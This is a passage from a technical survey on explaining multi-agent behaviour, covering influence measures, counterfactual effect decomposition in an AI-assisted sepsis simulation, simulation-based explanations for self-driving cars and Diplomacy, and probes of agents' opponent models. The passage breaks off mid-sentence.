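Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a direct measure of how much agent k's action changes agent j's. They used it as an extra reward during training, but we can equally compute it for agents that have finished learning. For one pair of agents, it is

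c = D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) · p(ã | s_j) ]

The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's actions given what k actually did. The second averages j's probabilities over every action k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero if they are the same. Averaged over many situations, the score equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's.

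In Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples and clean a river, Jaques and colleagues found that an agent trained with the extra reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A second agent that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and changed its planned actions. In a later experiment, in which agents could send messages, influence was above its average level in fewer than 10% of time steps. An average over a long record can therefore hide the few moments when one agent had much effect on another.

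The score measures causal influence only if agent k acts before j and the calculation holds fixed everything j observes and remembers. Otherwise a common cause can look like influence. For example, if two agents both set prices by following demand, their prices rise and fall together, and we can see that neither affects the other only if we hold demand fixed.

We apply the measure to the three sellers when demand is strong and there has been no earlier undercut. Agent k's action is the competitor's price yesterday, and j's is the seller's price today. The demand-follower and the untested seller price High whatever the competitor did, so both score zero.

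The retaliator's score depends on how likely the competitor was to undercut. If the competitor was certain to price High, the average includes no other possibility and the score is again zero. If it had a 1% chance of undercutting, the score is about 0.014 bits after a High price and 6.6 bits after an undercut. An analyst can also set the weights by hand. With equal weights on High and Low, the retaliator prices High with probability 1 after a High price and 0.5 on average, which gives log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The measure distinguishes the retaliator from the other two sellers only if someone tries the undercut or reads the response from the policy. It can't distinguish those two from each other.

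That one bit describes how the retaliator would respond. The response makes undercutting a bad idea for the competitor, but the score doesn't show that the competitor considered that response when it priced High.

The score also drops back to zero after the price war starts. The retaliator remembers the undercut and prices Low whatever the competitor did yesterday, so yesterday's price has no influence, even though an earlier price started the war. Some newer methods trace later effects or earlier causes. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces one agent's action, holds the state and the other agents' simultaneous actions fixed, and uses a learned model to predict how the teammates' later states would differ. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) starts from the agent where a failure appears and works backwards. It estimates how strongly small changes in each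 agent's action affect the others, and follows the strongest growing influence upstream until it finds no stronger source.

One agent can influence another without helping anyone. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the reward Jaques and colleagues designed is the same whether or not the influence benefits either agent. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, therefore combines a similar score with an estimate of how much the second agent's action was worth to the team.

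### Splitting an effect between agents and environment

An undercut affects the undercutter's earnings both directly and through everyone's later prices. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate these effects. The method is to take a record of what happened, change one action, and estimate how different the outcome would have been. This difference, the total counterfactual effect, is then divided into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the environment.

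Suppose two retaliators have been pricing High. We want to know how one seller's earnings would change if it undercut today, using a discount factor of 0.95. The calculation uses the two realistic cases in the first two rows below and two artificial cases that mix them.

| Seller's price today | Both sellers' later prices | Seller's total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 10 + 190 = 200 |
| Low | Low | 15 + 114 = 129 |
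| High | Low, as if it had undercut | 10 + 114 = 124 |
| Low | High, as if it had not undercut | 15 + 190 = 205 |

The total counterfactual effect of undercutting is 129 − 200 = −71. The *agent-specific effect* keeps today's price High but sets all later prices to what they would have been after an undercut, which gives 124 − 200 = −76. The *state-specific effect* changes today's price but keeps all later actions as they were, which gives 205 − 200 = 5.

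Triantafyllou and colleagues' theorem uses a third quantity, the *reverse state-specific effect*. We start from the case in which the seller undercut and both sellers responded, and then undo the undercut while keeping the responses. Here that gives 124 − 129 = −5. The theorem is

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

or −71 = −76 − (−5). The proof is one line of algebra, which adds and subtracts the value of the mixed case (here 124). In the example, the two parts are the familiar gain of 5 today and loss of 76 in the price war.

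Adding the agent-specific and state-specific effects would have given the same answer here, because undercutting gains 5 today whatever happens later, but this doesn't work in general. Suppose a patient recovers only if a doctor changes the drug today and then, in response, a nurse changes the dose tomorrow. Either change alone achieves nothing, so both effects are 0, although the total effect is 1. The theorem gets the right total by assigning all of it to the patient's state. We could equally begin with the state-specific effect and assign the rest to the agents, who would then get all of it. The split is therefore partly a convention when the two routes depend on each other.

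### The sepsis case

Triantafyllou and colleagues' main example is a simulated hospital where a clinician and an AI system treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts it or chooses another.

In one simulated case, the treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82, which is therefore the total counterfactual effect. Almost half of this apparent benefit (0.374) comes through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest (0.446) comes through the patient's state.

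The next step is to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. *Agent-Specific Effects* defines the effect through one agent by comparing three versions of events. The first is what happened, and the second is what would have happened after the alternative action. In the third, the original action stays the same, that agent acts as it would have in the second, and everyone else acts as they did in the first.

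Older methods, which trace an effect along chosen arrows in a causal diagram, can give wrong results here. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's advice and decides only by looking at the patient. A different recommendation could still change the patient's condition and so the clinician's later decisions. If we remove the arrow from the AI's recommendation to the patient's next state, the calculation leaves out this influence and assigns the clinician an effect of zero. If we keep the arrow, the calculation can assign a positive effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI.

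The agents' separate effects generally don't add up to their joint effect. In the price war, if only the rival's later prices fell, the undercutter would keep pricing High and earn 2 in each later period, for a total of 10 + 38 = 48 and an effect of −152. If only its own later prices fell, it would earn 10 + 285 = 295, an effect of +95. These two effects sum to −57, but the joint effect is −76.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, which always add up to the agents' joint effect. In the price war, the rival's value is −161.5. The value for the undercutter's own later prices is +85.5, because pricing Low protects the undercutter from part of the damage. Across 8,728 alternative actions in 600 failed sepsis treatments, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

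In the vasopressor case, the AI's later recommendations get the larger share. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this split to assign blame. A clinician should perhaps foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, but may be unable to predict how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. On that view, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10. This implies that about 0.22 of the 0.82 passes through the AI and about 0.16 through the clinician's own later decisions.

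They also divide the 0.446 among the patient's later states. Each state's share depends on how much knowing the chance events at that step would reduce our uncertainty about this part of the effect. Nearly all of it goes to step 13. An investigator can use this to decide which moment to look at, but it doesn't mean that the patient's condition at step 13 did most to bring about recovery. If nothing in the system were random, the method would give every state a score of zero.

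Over many cases, as expected, the clinician's share of the effect shrinks as the simulated clinician's trust in the AI grows, and it falls to zero when the clinician never overrides the AI. *Agent-Specific Effects* examines AI recommendations for which some alternative would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8. Even with a fairly trusting clinician, the effect through the clinician alone was above 0.75 in close to 40% of these cases. In those cases, someone judging the AI by the total effect would conclude that it had recommended a much worse treatment, when the main difference was in how the clinician would have reacted.

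### A planner that gets no credit

In the second experiment, a language model serves as planner and tells two actors, trained by reinforcement learning, which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. The actors move on a grid where some cells are colored and carry a random penalty. The penalty is much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the cell's color.

In the original run, both actors delivered pink objects and the total reward was 183.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues then forced the second actor to pick up a green object, and the planner responded by sending that actor to the green destination. In the counterfactual run they report, the total reward was 199.0, because the green object was worth 30 less but the penalty for the trips was 45.8 smaller.

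The penalty for a cell depends on both the route and the object, so the two routes of influence depend on each other. As expected, the agent-specific and state-specific effects did not add up to the total, but the theorem's version did.

The second actor received all of the agent-specific effect. The first actor received none because it did not react to the change. The planner did react, but it also received none because its instructions don't directly change the grid. When Triantafyllou and colleagues instead changed the planner's earlier instruction so that it told the second actor to pick up the green object, the total effect was the same, but this time all of it passed through the second actor's response and none through the environment.

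A score of zero for the planner is reasonable as a measure of whose later actions changed the reward, but it is a poor explanation of why the second actor went to the green destination, since the planner had told that actor to go there.

### Explaining an action instead of an outcome

We can answer that second question by putting the actor's move in place of the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definitions allow this because the variable to be explained can be any state or action, although in their experiments they explain only rewards and treatment success.

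The agent-specific effect sets every later action to what it would have been under the alternative. If those actions include the one we want to explain, the agent-specific effect always equals the total effect and the other part is always zero, so we learn nothing about how the effect came about. We should therefore change the calculation to set only the actions that come before the one we are explaining. The theorem still holds, because its proof works for any choice of mixed case.

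For example, two different programs could both play the retaliator's policy. The first permanently records any undercut and prices Low from then on. The second checks only the previous day's prices, and prices High if both sellers priced High and Low otherwise. After an undercut, it keeps pricing Low because its own price the day before was Low. In ordinary play, nobody could tell the two programs apart.

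Suppose the competitor undercut on Monday and returned to High on Tuesday, while the seller priced Low on both Tuesday and Wednesday. We want to explain Wednesday's price. If the competitor had priced High on Monday, either program would have priced High on Wednesday, so the total effect of Monday's price on the probability of a High price on Wednesday is 1 for each.

To compute the agent-specific effect, we keep Monday's undercut but set both sellers' Tuesday prices to High. The first program still has its note and prices Low on Wednesday, so none of the effect passes through Tuesday's actions. The second program reads two High prices and goes back to High. All of the effect therefore passes through the seller's own Tuesday price, since the competitor priced High that day anyway. If we had also set Wednesday's price, the agent-specific effect would have been 1 for both programs.

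In the same way, explaining the second actor's move, with the planner's instruction treated as an earlier action, would show how much the move depended on the instruction.

### What the calculation assumes

These calculations need a causal model, which gives each state and action as a function of what came before and some random noise. The analyst uses the record to infer what the noise could have been, changes one action, and replays events with the same noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues average over 100 such replays. They assume that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. This assumption fails if two sellers buy the same demand forecast and the analyst doesn't know about it, and one seller's price cut may then look like a response to the other's.

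Even perfect statistics can leave open whether a different action would have changed the outcome in a particular case. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients, and a patient who received the first one died. The same patients might recover under either treatment, in which case the second would have failed too. Or each treatment might cure exactly the patients the other doesn't, in which case the second would have worked. Both possibilities fit the same data, even from a randomized trial, because no patient receives both treatments under identical conditions.

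Triantafyllou and colleagues make the counterfactual answer unique by assuming *noise monotonicity*. The analyst puts each variable's possible values in order and assumes that a higher noise value never moves the result down that order. In the example, the patients with the best luck under one treatment would then also have the best luck under the other, so the second treatment would have failed. Observed frequencies cannot show that the assumption is wrong, because any set of probabilities is compatible with a model of this kind.

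*Agent-Specific Effects* tested how wrong inputs affect the scores, using a simple six-agent game with a known causal model. The scores stayed fairly accurate if the estimate of how often each agent moves at random was off by no more than 0.05. Putting the possible actions in the wrong order could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the correct order did little harm.

For software agents, part of the problem can be avoided. Jaques and colleagues note that they built all the relevant models and could store every input, so no hidden variable could distort their scores. A developer who also records the random numbers an agent uses can replay its choices exactly. No such record exists for patients or customers. In the sepsis simulation, the correct order was also unknown. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated that experiment with five other randomly chosen orders and reached similar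 conclusions, but those conclusions concern averages over thousands of actions. Scores for individual cases, such as the clinician's 73.5% share of the blame, can change even when the averages stay the same.

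## Simulating a changed or absent partner

With a simulator and copies of the agents' policies, we can test directly whether one agent's action depended on another agent. We rewind the simulation to a point before the action, remove the other agent or change its behavior, and run the simulation forward again. If the first agent now acts differently, its original action depended on the other agent.

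*MACIE* (2025) uses this procedure to compare outcomes. It replaces all of one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy, lets the other agents respond, and measures how much the outcome changes. To explain an action, we instead record what the agent whose action we are explaining does in each replay.

### Goals and other drivers in CEMA

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that answers questions about a self-driving car's decisions. In the first scenario, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and starts to slow down. The self-driving car moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why.

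CEMA rewinds to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 continuations. In each one, it randomly picks a destination and route for every other car, giving more weight to those that fit how that car has driven so far. The planner then chooses the self-driving car's moves. CEMA records whether the self-driving car changed lanes and how the drive went, including the travel time, any collisions and how sharply the car accelerated. It uses these records to give two kinds of explanation.

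The first kind is about the car's own goals. CEMA rewinds to just before the lane change, separates the simulations with a lane change from those without one, and compares their average results. The largest difference is in travel time, so CEMA's explanation is that changing lanes will get the car to its destination sooner.

The second kind is about the other cars' actions. CEMA rewinds further, to the start of the self-driving car's previous maneuver, because the cause may have come earlier. It describes each car by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is decelerating or turning right, separately for the time before the lane change began and the time after. It then fits a logistic regression to predict from these features whether the lane change happens. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. Before the lane change, the important features are that the other car was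 faster and moved over in front. Afterwards, they are that it is slower, decelerates and turns right.

The self-driving car can't have reacted to a turn that the other car had not yet made, so the later features describe what the planner predicted, while the earlier ones describe what it may have reacted to. Later events can also be effects of the self-driving car's own action. If a car behind brakes because the self-driving car pulled in front of it, the braking will accompany the lane change in the simulations, and the regression may rank this effect as a cause. The planner in this study largely avoids the problem because it draws the other cars' routes in advance, but the problem would arise in a simulator where the other cars respond to the self-driving car.

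In all four test scenarios, the causes CEMA found agreed with explanations that the planner's designers had written. When Gyevnar and colleagues increased the traffic in the first scenario to 20 cars, CEMA still identified the same main causes from among 180 features.

They also had 54 people watch animations of the scenarios and write 408 explanations of the car's behavior. Another 200 people rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's averaged about 3.3 and the human ones 0.16 less, a difference that was not statistically significant. When CEMA's explanations were not marked as such, the difference was 0.22 and statistically significant.

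Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before reading any explanations, and half answered afterwards. Trust was slightly higher in the second group, by 0.11 points. Because everyone read both kinds of explanation, this difference can't be attributed to CEMA's explanations alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars. Neither the trust scores nor the ratings measure whether an explanation is true.

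### A language model that questions the simulator

CEMA needs a probability model of how every agent may behave, and someone has to choose the features in advance. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, in which a language model chooses what to simulate and has four available queries.

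| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| ADD | Places a new vehicle at a given point, with a given destination |
| REMOVE | Takes one vehicle out from the start |
| WHATIF | Makes one vehicle carry out given maneuvers from a given time |
| WHAT | Gives one vehicle's state or action at a given time |

The language model first receives a written description of the scene and the user's question. In each round it sends a query, receives the result as text and drafts an explanation. It can continue for up to ten rounds but usually stops after about five, then writes a final explanation from all the information it has received.

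In the lane-change scenario, one model's explanation mentions two tests. The self-driving car stayed in its lane both when the simulator prevented the other car's maneuver and when the simulator removed the other car. The first test is more informative because it shows that the maneuver mattered, not just the other car's presence.

The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, each with up to five vehicles. For comparison, the same models explained the scenarios without a simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored every explanation, rating its correctness from 1 to 5 against one the researchers had written. Claude 3.5 also used each explanation to predict the car's destination and next action, choosing from four options each time.

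Perceived correctness rose for all five models. The researchers report gains of at least 7.7%, but the averages they list imply gains of 7% to 21%. Accuracy in predicting the destination rose by at least 23% for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. These gains are relative; with GPT-4.1, for example, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.73. Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

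The standard errors of these accuracies are about 0.1, so some of the changes could be due to chance. The comparison also favors AXIS, because its results use the explanation that the scoring model rated highest across all rounds, whereas a model without the simulator had only one attempt. The scoring model also often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people may not want. The researchers plan a study with human judges.

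Letting a language model choose the tests introduces new errors. In later rounds, one model removed vehicles unrelated to its earlier questions and based its new explanation only on the latest result. Its scores fell when it did this and mostly recovered in the next round.

### Players with mixed motives

In games where players' interests partly conflict, a move may be worth making because it helps or harms another player. Orner and colleagues therefore combine their forecasts of the other players' moves with two further methods.

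One method estimates how good a move is for every player. It simulates the next turn many times with that move fixed and everyone else following their policies, then averages each player's estimated prospects. In one Diplomacy position, Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople while attacking Venice. The estimates show that these moves are good for Turkey and bad for Italy, so both players may read them as signs of Austria's intentions.

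The other method measures how far two players' interests coincide by simulating the position many times, without fixing any move, and calculating the correlation between their prospects. A strong positive correlation suggests that the players are natural allies, and a strong negative one suggests that they are enemies. In 30 Diplomacy positions, the resulting rankings of friends and enemies matched the judgments of two human players better than random rankings did. But a common cause can mislead this method too. If Russia is about to attack either both Austria and Turkey or neither, Austria's and Turkey's prospects will be positively correlated even if the two never help each other.

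The first user study had 26 participants who knew the rules of Diplomacy, and the researchers kept the answers of 23. For each of three positions, participants rated how willing they were to choose a stronger and a weaker set of moves, before and after seeing an explanation. Forecasts of the other players' moves made 57% of participants more willing to choose the stronger set. Showing the estimated prospects and correlations instead made 65% more willing, as did showing all three methods together.

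Participants also rated how well they understood the effects of their preferred moves on friends and enemies. Forecasts alone led 23% to raise this rating, which was not a statistically significant increase. The figure was 36% with prospects and correlations, and 41% with all three methods.

The second study used a game inspired by the prisoner's dilemma. Three robbery suspects exchange private messages, and then each declares the other two guilty or innocent. Language-model agents played the suspects and were assigned personalities, such as a con artist and a trusting "simple person". The researchers recruited 38 graduate-level computer science students and kept 33, who compared two messages that one suspect could send. After the students saw an explanation giving estimated prospects and correlations, their answers moved towards the message with the better prospects in 73% of cases. In 59%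 of cases, their answers about which other suspect was friendlier moved towards the one indicated by the explanation. In 30%, the students said they understood the messages' influence better.

Both studies show that people follow these explanations. However, both defined the better option by its expected value, which most of the explanations displayed, and neither tested misleading explanations. We therefore can't tell whether the participants understood the games better or just trusted the numbers.

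The second study left out forecasts of the other players' replies because they are hard to produce for language models. Two messages with the same meaning rarely have the same wording, so it is hard to find the most common reply by counting. Orner and colleagues tried having each agent always choose the most probable next word. This sometimes led to outcomes that were unlikely when the agents chose their words with the usual randomness.

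### Questions about a whole team

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The method simulates many episodes and diagrams each one, showing which robots completed each task and which tasks are known to have come before others. If two robots work on separate tasks and never meet, their records may not show who finished first, in which case the diagram leaves those tasks unordered.

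The method uses these diagrams to answer three types of question: when certain robots do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what the team does next. To answer a "when" question, it searches for the shortest set of conditions that separates the points where the robots completed the task from all other points. One answer is that task A must be complete before robots 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete. "May" means the order of B and C is unknown in at least some episodes.

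In one study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly using summaries based on these diagrams, and 3.1 using a separate flowchart for each robot. In another study, 21 people predicted the team's behavior significantly better with the method's answers than with answers that merged separate explanations for each robot.

The word "must" is too strong, because the method relies only on observations of the team and never changes what a robot does. If robot 1 always happens to finish task A early, A will come before C in every episode even if C doesn't depend on A. To find out whether it does, we would have to stop robot 1 from doing A and see whether robots 2 and 4 still do C.

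*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) tests the importance of a partner in another way. Its agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The researchers recorded 1,500 games in each of five kitchens and used them to build a policy graph, which shows how often the agent took each action in each simplified state. A surrogate agent then played the game by looking up its actions in the graph. If the surrogate plays as well as the original agent, the simplified states probably contain the facts needed for a good policy.

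The full description of a state contains ten facts, two of them about the partner: what it is holding and which direction it is in. In one kitchen, where the equipment is divided so that neither cook can make soup alone, the surrogates needed the partner's direction to do well. In most of the other kitchens they needed neither fact, although including the partner's direction sometimes improved their scores.

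The partner may still have mattered in those kitchens, because the description also includes the state of the pots. An agent that fetches a dish because soup is cooking may be responding to onions that its partner put in. A surrogate can score well without copying the original faithfully. In two kitchens, surrogates that always took the original's most frequent action scored higher than the original.

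### States the policy never met

The ten facts allow more than 37 million combinations, far more than the agents ever encounter, and removing a partner can easily create an unfamiliar one. A surrogate acts at random when a state differs in more than one fact from every recorded state. A neural network still produces an action in an unfamiliar state, but that action may reveal little about why the agent behaved as it did in normal play.

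Suppose a seller follows the retaliator's rule, and its program takes the competitor's last price as an input. When we remove the competitor, the simulator sets that input to zero. The program treats zero as an undercut and prices Low, so the seller appears to have priced High because it had a competitor. If the simulator had kept the competitor's last price instead, the seller would have continued to price High, and we would have concluded that having a competitor was not the reason. The conclusion depends on how the simulator represents an absent competitor.

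Giving the partner a different action that it could have taken is safer. For example, the simulation can force the partner to undercut the seller's price, which could happen in the market. Some studies of pricing agents replace the partner with one from another training run, which at least gives the seller a real policy to respond to.

The simulated partners can reach unfamiliar states too. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a self-driving car departs from a recorded drive, the situation becomes less and less like the data the simulated drivers learned from. They may then respond in ways that real drivers would not, and the explanation will include their mistakes. Counting how often each replay leaves familiar states, as the Overcooked study does for its surrogates, gives some idea of how far to trust that replay.

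### Partners that can't respond

Some driving simulators replay the other cars' recorded movements. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,636 situations in which a self-driving car departs from the recorded drive and the other cars need to respond. When the other cars repeated their recorded movements instead, the self-driving car collided with at least one of them in 83% of the situations. The researchers chose situations that create conflict, so this figure is not typical of traffic. Still, someone who used such a replay to explain why the original driver didn't take a different route might cite a collision that real drivers would have prevented by braking.

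Replaying recorded actions can also make the better price look like a mistake. Suppose we want to know why the retaliator's competitor doesn't undercut, with the discount factor again at 0.95. If we replay the retaliator's recorded High prices while the competitor undercuts in every period, undercutting appears to be worth 300 and pricing High only 200. If the retaliator can respond, undercutting is worth 129, so the competitor does better by pricing High.

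The result can also depend on how the partners respond. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hagedorn and colleagues replaced rule-based simulated drivers with ones that had learned to respond to traffic. The driving programs they were testing scored lower, some by more than others, and their ranking changed.

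Even a perfect copy of the partner can give the wrong explanation if the agent whose action we are explaining expected the partner to behave differently. If a seller fears a price war that its competitor would never start, a replay with the real competitor won't explain the seller's caution. We would have to simulate the competitor as the seller imagines it, which requires evidence about the seller's predictions.

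### When either partner is enough

A replay can miss a cause when something else would have had the same effect. Suppose a self-driving car stops at a crossing with two pedestrians, and it would have stopped for either one alone. If we remove either pedestrian, the car still stops for the other, so each removal has an effect of 0 and neither pedestrian seems to have mattered. If we remove both, the car drives on, so their joint effect is 1. An AXIS query changes only one road user at a time, so AXIS could easily miss this joint effect.

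In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) measured how much removing other pedestrians from a simulated crowd changed one pedestrian's path. Removing some of them individually had almost no effect, but removing more than two of these pedestrians together often changed the path.

*CausalAgents* (2022) tests programs that predict traffic. Human labelers mark the road users that influence a self-driving car, and the test deletes the others, often all at once, on the assumption that the car would have driven the same way without them. This assumption can be wrong. Rahimi and colleagues say that the labelers overlook indirect influence. In their example, an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian change course, which makes a third slow down.

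Shapley values give credit to both pedestrians at the crossing. The first to join makes the car stop and the second changes nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders. But the shares would be the same if the car stopped only when both pedestrians were present. To tell the two rules apart, we need the results of removing each pedestrian separately.

| The car's rule | Effect of removing the first pedestrian | Effect of removing the second | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
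|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for either pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stop only if there are two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Varying everyone's behavior at random, as CEMA does, can also reveal both causes, because some simulations will contain only one pedestrian or neither. Suppose the car stops for either pedestrian, and each is at the crossing in half of the simulations, independently of the other. The car always stops when the first pedestrian is there and stops half the time otherwise, so the first pedestrian's score is the difference, 0.5. But if each pedestrian is there in 90% of the simulations, only about one simulation in a hundred contains neither. The car then stops 90% of the time even without the first pedestrian, and the score falls to 0.1 although the car follows the same rule.

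Sometimes a more exact question is enough to identify which agent explains an action. Suppose the first pedestrian steps out after three seconds and the second after five, and the car brakes as soon as it sees anyone. The car would still stop if either one were absent. But without the first pedestrian it would start braking two seconds later, while removing the second wouldn't change when it brakes. The first pedestrian therefore explains why the car braked when it did.

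If the timing doesn't help, we have to remove several agents together. With 19 other road users there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations, too many to test in most simulators. Removing each road user individually and then each pair takes only 190 replays, but it misses cases in which any one of three pedestrians was enough to stop the car.

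## Reading an agent's internal model of other agents

We need evidence of an agent's predictions to explain its action by what it expected other agents to do. Some agents contain an opponent model, which is an internal prediction of another agent's goals, policy or next action. The other agent can be a friend or a rival. Researchers can sometimes read this model and change it to see what the agent does. Other agents respond well to those around them without an opponent model.

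### Opponent models that designers build in

The most direct approach is to add a second network that learns to predict the other agent's next action. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes designs in which the policy also receives this network's activations, the intermediate values it computes to make its prediction.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a single network both to choose the agent's actions and to infer the other agent's goal. The network takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal, and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. When the other agent moves, the program runs the same network from the other's position, with the two goals swapped, and adjusts the guess, usually ten times, to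 make that move more probable. The agent is trained only to maximize its own reward.

An agent can use its own behavior to guess another agent's goal only if both would act in much the same way when given that goal. In three small games where this was roughly true, the agent settled on the right goal in about 60% to 80% of episodes.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent design called MIX. It uses four networks with memory, each of which receives the agent's current observation and previous action. During training, the first network learns to predict the opponent's next action, the second the opponent's current observation, the third a future state of the game, and the fourth the agent's own reward over the next several steps. The first three minimize the squared error of their predictions.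 The fourth learns to tell the reward the agent actually received apart from the rewards in other training examples.

Each network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the information it has extracted. Another layer, trained together with the policy, computes a weighted sum of the four embeddings. The policy receives this sum along with the agent's observation. MIX needs the opponent's actions and observations only during training.

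The guess in Raileanu and colleagues' design is easier to read than a MIX embedding because it is one of the possible goals, so we can look it up. The numbers in a MIX embedding have no labels, so someone has to decode them.

An opponent may also be learning, or may be predicting what the agent will do. Yu and colleagues' method starts with a model fitted to the opponent's past actions. It uses a learned simulator of the game to find the opponent's best replies to the agent's policy, then adjusts a copy of the opponent model to match them. Repeating this step produces a series of models, each representing an opponent that reasons one step further than the last. The agent combines them, giving more weight to those that best predict the opponent's recent actions. An explanation could cite these weights to show how many steps ahead the agent took its opponent to be reasoning.

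### Opponent models that arise in training

Agents can also learn to represent their partners when neither their design nor their training objective requires it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to play the soup-making game Overcooked and rewarded them only for soup. Their partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and how quickly they served. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, but had to learn from experience which one the partner did faster.

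The researchers paired the trained agents with 46 different partners and recorded the agents' memory. A simple classifier could estimate the partner's speed at each job from this memory. At the start of an episode, it did no better than a classifier trained on random data, but it improved as the agent spent more time with its partner. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, the agent soon reassigned the jobs.

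Two comparison groups help show what produced this information. Some agents met the same variety of partners but couldn't assign jobs, and their memory contained much less information about the partner's speed. Other agents could assign jobs but had trained with only one partner, so they had never needed to tell partners apart. The classifier still did better on them than on the agents that couldn't assign jobs. A network with memory therefore stores some facts about its partner whether or not they are useful to its policy.

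### How a probe works

The classifier in that study is a probe. To train one, researchers run the network in many episodes where they know a particular fact, such as the partner's speed, and store the network's activations. They then train a small classifier to predict that fact from the activations, leaving the network unchanged, and test it on held-out episodes. Most probes are linear, which means they only compute weighted sums. A more powerful classifier might compute the fact from a record of the game stored in the activations, even if the network never did.

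Even a linear probe needs a baseline. The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common answer, but a probe can beat it by reading a copy of the agent's input. Researchers can rule this out by training the same kind of classifier directly on the input. They can also train it on the activations of a network with random weights.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used this last baseline, an untrained network. They trained a linear probe on 1,600 episodes to identify which opponent a MIX agent was facing, and tested it on another 400. In all three games, the probe was more accurate on the trained agent than on the untrained network. In Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, results from the untrained network were close to chance, so nearly all the information about the opponent came from training. The probe could also identify the opponent from the part of MIX that had learned only to predict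 the agent's own future rewards, which shows that an agent's reward predictions can reveal which opponent it is facing.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed three language models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- a repeated game with two actions, against an opponent whose fixed strategy the model had to work out
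- a poker game with three players and 20 cards
- The Chameleon, in which everyone except one player knows a secret word and the others try to identify that player

The probes read activations from the middle layers at the last point before the model chose its action. The researchers also asked the models directly about the same hidden facts. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers. The exception was the secret word. For that comparison, the researchers used a different kind of probe, which compares activations with the model's representations of the candidate words.

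A baseline linear classifier given only the game's history predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, since counting the opponent's past actions is almost enough to identify it. The probe's accuracy on strategy is therefore weak evidence that the language model had inferred anything. For the opponent's type and the game's Nash equilibrium, the same baseline stayed close to chance, so the language model must have computed some of the information the probe found.

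Sobotka and colleagues use "internal belief" to mean what a linear probe can decode from the model, and note that philosophers and psychologists may use "belief" differently. These beliefs systematically gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and over long games they drifted away from what the evidence supported.

### Driving networks that notice other cars too late

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, applied probes to three kinds of driving network. One had learned to imitate recorded human drivers, one had learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and one predicted the movements of many vehicles at once. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained linear probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. Other probes predicted the car's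 own future position.

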